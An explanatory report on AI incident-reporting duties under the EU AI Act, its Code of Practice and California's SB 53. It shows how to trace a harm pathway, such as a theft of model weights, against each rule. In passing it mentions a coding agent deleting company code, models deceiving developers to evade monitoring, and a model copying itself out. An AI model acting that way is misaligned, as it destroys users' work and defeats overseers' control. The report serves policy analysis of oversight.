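# Tracing harm pathways to find gaps in AI incident reporting

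## AI incidents, near misses and the duties to report them

AI incident reporting means telling a public authority, or another body responsible for safety, that an AI system has caused harm or come close to causing it. Airlines, nuclear plants and hospitals have used such reporting systems for decades, and lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have now written comparable duties for AI companies. A duty to report helps only if somebody sees the event, recognises that the law covers it, and reports it while action is still possible. An analyst can test a rule by tracing a realistic incident from the first fault to the spread of the harm, asking at each stage who knew what and whether the rule would have required anyone to report. The test needs clear terms for the stages and an exact account of what the rules require.

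### From hazard to harm

The most widely used definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. It defines an *AI incident* as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and an *AI hazard* as an event or condition that could plausibly lead to an incident.

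Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, divide the path to harm more finely. A *hazard* is a condition of the system itself. It becomes a *situation* when the system meets an outside environment where that condition can matter. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and a *harm event* is one that did. For example, a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software with little supervision, might tend to run destructive commands when a task stalls. That tendency is a hazard. A company that gives the agent the password to its live customer database has created a situation. If the agent then tries to delete the database, the company has had a near miss if a permission check stops the command and a harm event if the records are deleted. Wei and Heim list a similar case among known harms, in which a general-purpose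 system deleted all of a company's code.

Wei and Heim use "incident" for both harm events and near misses, whereas the OECD classes a near miss as a hazard because nobody was harmed. Anyone comparing incident counts or laws has to check which definition each one uses. The OECD's definition fits the law better, since nearly all legal reporting duties so far are triggered by harm.

Wei and Heim draw on nine safety-critical American industries to identify seven choices in the design of a reporting system: its goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, the point at which reporting begins, whether reporting is mandatory, how anonymous reporters remain, and what the recipient does afterwards. The goal constrains the other choices, because holding companies to account requires fines, and the prospect of a fine discourages the frank reports needed for learning. Wei and Heim found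 that systems which try to do both are rare, and suggest building separate ones. The AI duties in Europe and California are mandatory and carry penalties, which puts them closer to accountability, although California's legislature also justified its law as a way to keep authorities informed of emerging risks.

### Who takes part

An AI incident can involve five kinds of actor. The *model developer* trains the underlying model. The *deployer* uses an AI system in its own work, such as a hospital using a triage tool. A *platform operator* runs the service that the system acts on or sends its output through, such as a cloud host, a code repository or a social network. The *affected person or company* bears the harm, often without having chosen to deal with AI. The *regulator* receives reports and can order corrective steps. EU law adds the *provider*, the company that puts a system or model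 on the market under its own name. A model developer is usually a provider, and so is a software firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model.

A single party rarely holds all the facts about an incident. Wei and Heim cite research estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the reporting systems of the US Federal Aviation Administration. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff filed 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that other people had also filed. AI law relies on fewer informants. The duty to report falls mainly on the company that made the model or system, and neither the EU nor the Californian rules require a platform operator, as such, or a victim to report.

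### Reporting, sharing, response and escalation

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, distinguishes three of the activities that people often call "reporting". *Information sharing* is the continuous and mostly voluntary exchange of findings about weaknesses and threats among developers, researchers and governments before anything has gone wrong. *Incident reporting* is a formal notice to a designated authority after an event that meets set criteria, and it usually goes one way, from company to government. *Incident response* is the work of containing the event and repairing the damage, which the developer's own technical, legal and security teams normally lead.

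*Escalation* is a further step, in which someone who already knows of an incident passes it to a body with wider powers or a wider view. For example, a national regulator might alert the European Commission, or a state office might alert the federal government. Even if a company reports an incident on time, the office that receives the report may not escalate it.

The Forum would keep near misses and other early signs mostly in the voluntary channel. It argues that broad mandatory triggers would bury serious cases under trivial ones and make companies wary of sharing. The concern about volume is reasonable, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports. Under a March 2025 agreement, they use the voluntary channel to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum plans to explore sharing with governments,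 but for now a near miss reported only through this channel reaches a developer's competitors and no public authority.

The Forum also objects to deadlines that require a finished analysis of causes. Existing laws already partly meet this objection, because both the EU's Article 73 and California's statute let a company file a report first and complete or correct it later.

### The duties in outline

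Three sets of duties were on the books in the EU and California by October 2026.

| Duty | Reportable event | Who reports to whom | Time limit | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | Provider to the national market surveillance authority, in some cases to the EU's AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 2 August 2026 formally, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
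| EU AI Act, Article 55, with Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Provider to the AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Under the Code: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident involving a frontier model | Frontier developer to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, where death or serious physical injury is imminent | 1 January 2026 |

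### The European Union

Both European duties use the term *serious incident*, which Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines. The European Commission (2025) repeats the definition in draft guidance that it sought to align with the OECD's work: "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" one of four harms. The list, as SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces it, covers:

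- a person's death, or serious damage to someone's health;
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure, if it is both serious and irreversible;
- a breach of the duties by which EU law protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The verb "leads to" excludes near misses. The adjectives narrow the list further, except for the fundamental-rights item, which has no severity qualifier. On a plain reading, a power cut that engineers reverse within hours is not an "irreversible" disruption, however many homes it affects, so it counts only if it also causes one of the other harms. What counts as "serious" remains a matter of judgement, and *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identified the difficulty of applying that threshold uniformly as a key problem with the scheme, above all for high-risk systems.

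Article 73 covers *high-risk* systems. These are AI systems in certain products regulated under the laws listed in Annex I of the Act, and systems for sensitive uses such as hiring or credit, which are listed in Annex III. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. In any case, it must report within 15 days after it "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the serious incident. For a death, the outer limit is ten days, and suspicion of a causal link is enough to require a report. The limit is two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", a term from EU consumer law for unlawful conduct that harms, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of individuals. All of these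 outer limits run from awareness, so an incident that neither the provider nor the deployer notices does not trigger them.

After submitting the report, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could interfere with a later inquiry into the causes. The national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident, whether or not it has acted.

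Article 73 also has exceptions that matter when tracing a case. If an AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, Article 73 requires the provider to report only infringements of fundamental rights. A patient's death from the same device would be reported under medical device law instead. A similar exception covers Annex III systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU legislation.

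The second European duty concerns models. Article 55 applies to *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, meaning the most capable models, whose failures could spread widely through the products that other companies build on them. Their providers must report serious incidents, together with possible corrective measures, without undue delay. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out how a provider can meet this duty, and Commitment 9 of the Code's safety and security chapter turns "undue delay" into days. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's guide, gives the schedule:

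- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model);
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights.

The provider then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It may cover several similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest incident.

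The five-day class has no counterpart among the four harms of Article 3(49). Theft of a model's weights may injure nobody for months, yet the Code sets a shorter deadline for reporting it than for reporting a death. Signatories must also look for incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), they must monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give downstream developers, users and third parties a clear channel for reporting to them. This can help a model developer learn some of the facts it cannot see in its own logs.

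Companies choose whether to sign the Code. A recital (an explanatory, non-binding passage) in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and creating no presumption that signatories comply with the law. Providers may still rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate. The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes the template as a means of demonstrating compliance with Article 55.

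### Which European duties apply now

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the duty for general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025. The fines for providers of these models followed a year later.

The start date of Article 73 is less clear. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but six days earlier Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force and postponed part of the Act. Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which classify systems as high-risk and set the main requirements for them, now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, and the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not postpone that chapter. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, interprets the Omnibus as leaving unchanged the start date of any obligation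 it does not specifically address. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu also gives 2 August 2026.

Article 73 therefore formally applies. But it binds "providers of high-risk AI systems", and the provisions that make a system high-risk do not apply yet. The more natural reading is that the duty binds nobody before December 2027. Two recitals in the Omnibus support this reading. Under one, the Commission is to write requirements modelled on Article 73, among other provisions, into machinery law by 2 August 2028, so that they start together with the high-risk rules. Under the other, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on providers' plans for monitoring systems after sale. Two points support the opposite reading, that the duty already binds providers. A company can already work out from the Act's text whether its system will count as high-risk, and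 the legislators chose to postpone three named sections but not Chapter IX. No court or regulator appears to have settled the point, so a cautious provider would report.

Some systems will remain exempt even after the later dates. Under the Omnibus, if one unit of a type and model was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, further units face no additional obligations as long as the design stays the same. The provider of a hiring tool that went on sale in 2025 and never changes significantly may therefore have no duty to report under Article 73, even in 2028.

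The guidance on Article 73 is also late. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft on 26 September 2025, and companies could comment until 7 November, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). The Commission does not appear to have issued a final version by early October 2026. The draft expressly excludes general-purpose models, so it does not help with the one European duty that plainly applies already.

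### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to *frontier developers*: those who have trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any *critical safety incident* involving such a model. The duty stands in section 22757.13(c) of the Business and Professions Code, and the definition in section 22757.11(d) has four branches:

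1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or tampering with them or copying them out, if it "results in death or bodily injury";
2. actual harm, where it comes from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
3. a loss of control over a frontier model, again only where it ends up "causing death or bodily injury";
4. deception by a frontier model to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside any evaluation meant to provoke it, "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

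SB 53 defines the same term a second time in section 1107(c) of the Labor Code, as part of its whistleblower protections. The first branch of that definition also covers theft of weights that results in "damage to, or loss of, property", and it extends to foundation models below the frontier threshold. A reader could easily confuse the two definitions and conclude that a developer must report a weight theft that caused only financial damage. Under the Business and Professions Code, which sets the reporting duty, the developer does not have to report such a theft unless another branch applies.

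The second branch depends on the definition of catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The statute does not make clear whether the resulting harm must reach that scale to be reportable, or whether a smaller harm of the same kind is enough. If it must reach that scale, an agent that broke into another company's servers, hurt nobody and caused $10 million in damage would fall outside the first three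 branches. Only the fourth branch requires no harm, and it covers only deception of the developer.

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident arose from the developer's internal use of the model. Members of the public can report through the same channel, but the Office only has to review reports from developers. Penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report incidents but doesn't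 face that fine if it fails to.

The Office or the Attorney General may then pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, taking trade secrets and security into account. This escalation is discretionary, whereas Article 73 makes it compulsory. The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, and CalMatters (2025) pointed out that even legislators' copies may be redacted. From 2027 the Office will publish anonymised totals once a year.

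### New York, Illinois and the count of jurisdictions

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in 2027. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) groups it with California's SB 53, describing both as laws that apply to only a handful of frontier developers, cover only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control, and don't require reports to be made public. This description is slightly too narrow for SB 53, because a single bodily injury is enough under the first and third branches of its definition.

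Mengesha and colleagues also criticise the EU for sending its two streams of reports to different bodies with no mandate to consolidate them. The reports start out separately, but national authorities must forward theirs to the Commission, which includes the AI Office. Both streams should therefore reach the Commission, though Article 73 does not require anyone there to read them together.

As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with a mandatory scheme specific to AI incidents. By their count, Illinois, where the corresponding measure is SB 315, had no such duty in force. Wei and Heim, writing before California acted, counted China alongside the EU because China's 2023 rules require generative AI providers to report "illegal content" to the government. The two counts use different definitions of an incident, since the Chinese rules require a provider to report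 forbidden text from its chatbot whether or not the text harmed anyone.

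## How to trace a harm pathway against a reporting rule

A *harm pathway* is the sequence of stages from a hazard, through a triggering event, to harm and its spread. A *walkthrough* applies a reporting rule to the pathway stage by stage, using only what people knew at each stage. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) carried out what appears to be the first systematic walkthrough for AI. They wrote a framework for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, then applied it to ten documented incidents. For each one, they asked whether the framework would have triggered escalation, at which decision point, and on what evidence at different times. They then varied the facts to see when the answer changed.

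The team tested its own framework on the ten incidents, but for the EU AI Act and SB 53 it mainly compared the legal texts with its criteria. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado (2026) recommend walkthroughs of existing frameworks as an immediate next step, with escalation points that depend on who can observe which data and when.

### The procedure

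Applied to a law, a walkthrough has six steps.

1. **Choose an incident.** The analyst picks a case and explains, before starting, why an authority would need to hear of it and by when. Without that explanation a negative result means little, because a good rule ignores trivial events.
2. **Order its stages.** The list runs from the hazard to the spread of the harm. It also includes the moments at which somebody learns something, since legal deadlines usually run from awareness or discovery.
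3. **Record what each actor knew at each stage.** The record separates what an actor knew from what it could have found in its own data and from what it learned later. A file that investigators compile a year afterwards may contain every fact, although no single party held them all at the time.
4. **Apply the rule's wording to that knowledge.** The analyst checks each element in turn: whether the rule covers the company, the model, the event and the harm, how certain the causal link must be, and what starts the clock.
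5. **Mark where the rule fires or fails, and name the words responsible.** If the definition leaves the event out, legislators have to change the definition. If the definition fits but the company cannot see the harm, somebody else has to supply the missing data. If the report is due only after the useful period has passed, the rule needs an earlier trigger.
6. **Change one fact and repeat.** When only one fact differs between two runs, any difference in the result comes from that fact.

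### A worked example: the theft of a model's weights

Suppose a thief breaks into the systems of a large AI developer and copies the weights of its most capable model. The model exceeds California's computing threshold and counts as a general-purpose model with systemic risk in the EU. The developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice. A criminal group obtains the copy and uses it in an attack that disables a hospital's computers, and a patient dies because treatment comes too late.

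The authorities would need to hear about this theft early. Once a copy is on someone else's machines, the developer cannot recall it, watch how people use it or switch it off. Investigators might still trace the thief or warn likely targets, but only before the first attack.

| Stage | What the developer knows | What others know | SB 53 | EU AI Act, Article 55 alone | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
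| Intrusion, day 0 | Nothing yet | Only the thief knows | No report due | No report due | No report due, because the developer is unaware |
| Copying, day 9; the developer notices on day 12 | Someone has copied data out of the store that holds the weights | The thief has the model | No report due, because nobody is hurt | Doubtful | Report due by day 17 |
| Use by the thief, from day 40 | Nothing new | The criminal group is running the model | No report due | Doubtful | Follow-up reports continue |
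| Harm, day 120 | At most, a news story about a hospital | The hospital knows of the attack and the death, but not which model the attackers used | Definition met, but the developer has not discovered it | Definition met, but the developer does not know | No new report due until the developer suspects a link |
| Attribution and spread, day 200 | Police link the attack to the stolen model | Other groups now have copies | Report due by day 215 | Report due "without undue delay" | Report on the death due by day 210 |

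Under SB 53, the developer has nothing to report when it notices the theft on day 12, because the theft has not yet hurt anyone. The event meets the law's definition of a reportable incident once the patient dies on day 120. But the 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, and the developer cannot yet connect the hospital to its model. It makes that connection on day 200, so the report is due on day 215, 203 days after the developer noticed the theft and 95 days after the death.

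The separate 24-hour duty does not obviously help, because under the theft branch an event becomes a critical safety incident only after it has hurt someone. On a literal reading, the developer could foresee the first death and still have no duty under this clause to warn anyone. A court might read the clause more broadly, since the Act is to be construed liberally to serve its purposes (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

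An employee could still take information to the Attorney General or a federal authority on day 12. The statute protects staff who do this if they work on the risk of critical safety incidents and have reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic risk" includes risks from the way a developer stores a model, so careless storage of dangerous weights could qualify. The state could learn of the danger early this way, but only if an employee chooses to report it.

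In the EU, Article 73 does not apply at any stage, because it covers high-risk systems that a provider has placed on the market, and the thief's copy is not one. Article 55 does bind the developer, but it relies on the Act's definition of a serious incident, which requires one of four harms. On day 12, the only one that might apply is "serious harm to property". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms undefined or vague. A lawyer could argue that copying an asset worth hundreds of millions of euros seriously harms its owner's property, or that it does not, because the owner still has everything it had before. SB 53 expressly defines property to include intangible property, but its reporting duty for theft does not use the term.

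Only the Code of Practice has a clear early trigger, a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. A reasonable likelihood that the signatory's model was involved is enough to start the five days. The Code defines weight exfiltration to include unauthorised *access* to the weights in their secure storage as well as their transfer, so a signatory might have to report even if it caught the intruder before any copying. In the example, the Code's report is due on day 17, and SB 53 requires one 198 days later on the same facts.

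The better reading of the Code is that a signatory must report the theft itself, because a five-day limit for stolen weights would have little purpose if the signatory had to wait for a death. A reluctant signatory could argue that even this trigger requires harm, since under the Code the Act's definitions prevail over the Code's own wording in a conflict, and the Act's definition of "serious incident" requires harm. A developer that never signed the Code would have only the doubtful reading of Article 55 to go by.

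Even if one AI rule would not have led to a report, another law might have. NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, requires reporting in sectors including health, so the hospital might have to report the attack soon after day 120, though it would probably not know that a stolen model was involved. Gomez and colleagues list mapping such related laws as a priority for future research.

### Changing one fact

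Small changes to the example alter the results considerably.

- **Nobody is hurt.** The attack destroys equipment and records worth €20 million, but every patient survives. SB 53's theft branch never applies. The EU definition plausibly does, through serious harm to property. Gomez and colleagues cite the whistleblower definition, which includes property damage, so an analyst who took the rule from their paper would record a report that the statute does not require.
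- **The model is smaller.** The developer trained it with more than 10^25 computing operations but fewer than 10^26. The EU threshold for presuming a model to have high-impact capabilities is the lower figure, and California's threshold for a frontier model is the higher one. The developer must follow the European rules, while SB 53 merely encourages it to report.
- **The model copies itself out.** The Code's definition expressly includes this case. SB 53 might also require a report before anyone is hurt, if the model deceived its developer along the way in a manner that satisfied the deception branch.
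- **The developer notices nothing.** It first hears of the theft from the police on day 200. The Code's five days start then, and its report is due on day 205, only ten days before California's.

As the last variant shows, an early trigger depends heavily on detection. The example's three-day delay favours the Code, because detection can take much longer. In the SolarWinds espionage campaign, attackers kept their access for about fourteen months before anyone discovered them, according to Gomez and colleagues, and compromised updates reached roughly 18,000 organisations in that time.

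In a further variant, drawn from a real dispute, a rival uses *distillation* (training one model on the outputs of another) to copy a model's abilities without taking its weights. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI created more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and used them for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports a broader accusation from September 2026, when the three US agencies warned that six China-based firms had run distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

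SB 53's theft branch could not apply to distillation at any stage, even if the resulting model later contributed to a death, because nobody gained access to the original model's weights. The Code's five-day class might apply if the use of false accounts amounted to a serious cybersecurity breach. However, the Code's examples are weight exfiltration and cyberattacks, and mass use of a public service under false names does not clearly fit either. The developer has better evidence of distillation than of theft, since every exchange passes through its servers. A lawmaker might still treat distillation as less urgent than theft, because the resulting model may not be able to do everything the original can.

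### What other methods contribute

Engineers and emergency planners have several established methods for tracing accidents. Gomez and colleagues say their own method was inspired by tabletop exercises and by early experience with reporting thresholds under DORA, the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance. Analysts can use event trees, bow-tie diagrams and System-Theoretic Process Analysis to address questions that a walkthrough leaves open.

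An *event tree* starts from one initiating event and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along a branch to obtain the probability of that outcome. For a reporting rule, the branch that matters might be:

P(timely report) = P(company notices) × P(event is reportable, given that it notices) × P(company reports in time, given both)

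With illustrative values of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the result is about 0.5, so about half the cases would be missed even though each step usually succeeds. The formula also shows which improvements would make little difference. In the theft example, the middle term under SB 53 is close to zero until someone is hurt, so doubling the developer's chance of noticing the theft would hardly raise the chance of an early report. But event trees need reliable frequencies, which nobody has for the theft of frontier models. A walkthrough can identify the step that fails without them, but it cannot show how often that step would matter.

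A *bow-tie diagram* puts one event in the middle, such as the loss of a model's weights. Its causes are on the left, with the barriers that might prevent the event, and its consequences are on the right, with the barriers that might limit them. A report to the authorities is a barrier on the right, and it works only if it comes before the consequence. SB 53's trigger for reporting theft would appear to the right of the injury that an early report might have prevented. The diagram also shows other barriers, such as encryption or a warning to hospitals, so a legislator can see whether the report is the last defence or one of many.

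*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed with colleagues at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. The analyst maps who controls whom, by what actions and on what feedback, then asks how each action could become unsafe. Perhaps nobody takes it, someone takes it when they should not, it comes too early or too late, or it stops too soon or lasts too long. In the theft example, the regulator controls developers through orders and advice, and incident reports are part of its feedback. On day 12 no part of this structure has failed, and the developer has complied with Californian law, but the regulator lacks the feedback it would need to act. STPA is good at finding failures of this kind. It can also represent loops that a list of stages misses. For example, fear of a penalty might lead a company to investigate less thoroughly and so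 know less at every later stage.

Methods for investigating human error are closer to a walkthrough. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts them to AI agents, which act on the world through tools such as browsers and code environments. The paper sorts causes into system factors, such as training data; contextual factors, such as a malicious web page; and cognitive errors, such as misreading a user's request. It then lists the evidence needed to test each suspected cause: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools. An analyst can use this list in the third step of a walkthrough to check which party holds each record. Incident analysis aims to find the cause, so it can succeed even if that takes years, but a reporting rule that depends on the same finding will have failed by then.

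In a *tabletop exercise*, a facilitator reveals an unfolding incident in stages, and participants decide how to respond using the information they have so far. This tests how people apply a rule as well as how it is worded, whereas a walkthrough assumes that a company reports once the rule requires it. In an exercise, the company's lawyers might spend a week debating whether a harm is "serious", or discover that nobody knows which office should receive the report. Gomez and colleagues worked from documents and leave validation through tabletop exercises to future work. The judgements in their tests therefore come from the people who wrote the framework, without the pressure that a company or regulator would face.

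### Where realistic pathways come from

A pathway is realistic if each stage has happened somewhere, or people who run such systems accept that it could, and if the intervals between stages resemble those in real cases. These intervals vary widely. The NotPetya malware spread so fast that, as Gomez and colleagues point out, defenders had no time to detect it, while the SolarWinds attackers stayed hidden for more than a year. A rule with a 15-day reporting limit might be adequate for an incident like SolarWinds but useless for one like NotPetya.

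Public incident databases are the obvious place to start, and a review of the field by Gomez and colleagues describes two of them. The AI Incident Database (AIID), the largest, takes submissions from the public and has editors review them. Most entries appear weeks or months after the event. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor is automated and much quicker, processing over 150,000 news articles a day and recording events within one to four days. However, it stops collecting articles about an event after four days and is likely to record later coverage as a separate event. An incident whose harm emerges slowly, like the theft in the example, could therefore be recorded as several unconnected events.

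A third collection, AIAAIC, covers incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) found that AIAAIC and the AIID both grew steeply but had substantially different totals, probably because they defined harm and collected cases differently. The MIT AI Risk Repository instead supplies categories of harm and a five-level severity scale, which help to describe the end of a pathway. Its severity ratings are uncertain because its human and automated raters disagreed in 20% of cases.

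These databases rarely contain what the third and fourth steps require. According to Gomez and colleagues, over a third of recent incidents have no known developer, and entries seldom identify the model version even when the developer is known. Drug regulators can trace a bad reaction to a particular batch, but a typical AI record is closer to a report that "a medicine caused harm". An analyst who does not know which model was involved cannot tell whether it exceeded 10^26 computing operations, or whether SB 53 applied as a result. As of a 2024 review, only 214 of more than 750 AIID incidents were annotated under the harm taxonomy that Hoffmann and Frase describe.

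Some annotations in the AIID label claims about cause by confidence, as *known or observed*, *potential or likely*, or *unclear or disputed*. These labels can affect the legal result. Under the EU's Code, a reasonable likelihood that the model was involved can be enough to require a report, but SB 53's theft branch requires that the theft actually "results in" death or injury. An analyst should therefore keep the label attached to each fact and, when a decisive fact is only likely, run the walkthrough twice, once assuming the fact is true and once assuming it is false.

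Company disclosures supply some of the internal detail that news reports lack. Only Anthropic can see its account records, so only it could have counted the fraudulent accounts in its distillation case, and outsiders cannot easily check the figure. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the accusation. Court records can be better evidence, because a court can compel a company to produce internal messages and logs, often with dates that show who knew what and when. But they arrive late and exist only where somebody sued or prosecuted. For psychological harm from chatbots, Gomez and colleagues found that the lawsuits, hospital admissions and clinical reports came mostly from the United States, although people use the products worldwide.

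### Selection and hindsight

Databases that depend on news reports mostly contain harms that became visible. A reporting rule is most likely to miss harms that nobody noticed, or that nobody connected to AI. An analyst who tests a rule only on database cases will therefore tend to overrate it.

The error can be large. Suppose a rule catches 90% of harms that reach the news and 10% of those that don't, and four out of five harms never reach the news. A test on database cases would give a success rate of 90%, but the true rate would be 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%.

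The gaps in coverage follow patterns. Hoffmann and Frase, whose framework draws on about 100 annotated incidents, distinguish tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost income, from intangible harm, such as psychological damage. Tangible harm is easier to verify, so records of it are more consistent. Media attention also shifts over time. Gomez and colleagues cite a fall in reported discrimination incidents in 2025, with no evidence that discrimination itself had declined. The OECD monitor is skewed towards English-language outlets, a particular weakness when testing an EU rule because the EU has 24 official languages.

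Near misses are even scarcer in incident databases. By Gomez and colleagues' own account, the AIID accepts alleged harms and near-harms, and the OECD places near misses among its hazards, so their claim that existing databases systematically exclude events without actual harm is too strong. Their test set includes a database exposure that researchers found and reported before it did much damage. But that case became public because the researchers chose to publish it. A near miss that a developer finds and fixes internally has no such route into a database.

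The same problem limits what the ten-incident test can show. Nine of the ten cases have AIID entries, and the team selected all ten to cover different kinds of risk, so the share that led to escalation is weak evidence of how often the framework would work in practice. None of the ten was a theft of weights, so they can't be used to check the argument that current law reacts too late to such a theft. That argument is based on the wording of the rules, which supports it well in California's case, and on reasoning about what a developer can see.

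Hindsight also distorts a walkthrough because someone who knows how a case ended tends to find the early signs clearer than they were. In February 2026 a gunman attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had earlier closed the attacker's ChatGPT account over violent content but had not told the police, because the case did not meet its internal threshold for a credible and imminent risk. After the shooting, the threshold looks plainly too high. To judge it fairly, an analyst would need to know how many other accounts OpenAI had closed for similar reasons and how many of their owners went on to hurt anyone, because with a lower threshold OpenAI would have reported those cases to the police too.

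An analyst can reduce this bias by dating every fact and, at each stage, leaving out anything an actor learned later. It also helps if one person writes the record for each stage and another applies the rule without knowing the outcome. The test set should include alarming cases that led to no harm, because a rule that requires a report for every alarm would look perfect if tested only on disasters.

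Structured variants and invented scenarios can fill some of the gaps in the databases. A structured variant starts from a documented case and changes one fact, so the evidence still supports most of the pathway. (The AIID uses "incident variant" to mean another real instance of the same failure.) An invented scenario can represent an event that nobody has documented, but the analyst has to supply every stage and interval. In the theft example, setting the developer's discovery at day 12 made the Code look far better than SB 53, while setting it at day 200 nearly erased the difference.

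With that much freedom, an analyst could construct a scenario that makes almost any rule fail. To guard against this, the analyst can publish the record for each stage, with the reasons for each date, so that developers and security specialists can dispute them. The analyst can also invite someone who supports the rule to propose variants in which it works. If the rule fails for all the dates that both sides consider plausible, its wording is probably the cause. If the result depends on which of those dates are used, the analyst needs to find out how quickly companies actually detect such events.

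## Who can observe each stage, and when

An analyst has to work out who can tell that a rule's trigger condition has been met, and how soon, because the result of a walkthrough can depend on when somebody notices the event.

### When an actor can use a trigger

Actor *a* can use a trigger C at time *t* only if D(a, t), the data it has at that time, is enough to decide whether C is met, to the standard of proof that the rule sets. This report calls that condition *observability*. The same logs may be enough for a rule that requires a reasonable likelihood but too little for one that requires proof.

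Many legal triggers combine two conditions, which makes them harder to apply. In the theft example, the developer knew of the copying and the hospital knew of the death, so neither could tell whether SB 53's full condition was met.

An actor may also have the right data but never examine it. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, another account of the ten-incident test, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) note that developers may not have set up their monitoring to reveal the patterns that matter. In that case, a better-worded trigger would not help, and the developer would need a duty to look for those patterns.

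Observability alone is not enough, because the information also has to arrive in time:

detection + assessment + reporting + response < time from the event until the harm becomes irreversible

Detection lasts until somebody notices the event, and assessment lasts until their organisation decides that the rule applies. Reporting ends when the authority receives the report, and response ends when somebody has acted on it. If a provider takes the full 15 days allowed under Article 73 and the authority takes its full seven, 22 days pass after detection. Article 73 applies only once a serious incident has occurred, so any harm they might still prevent would come from a later incident.

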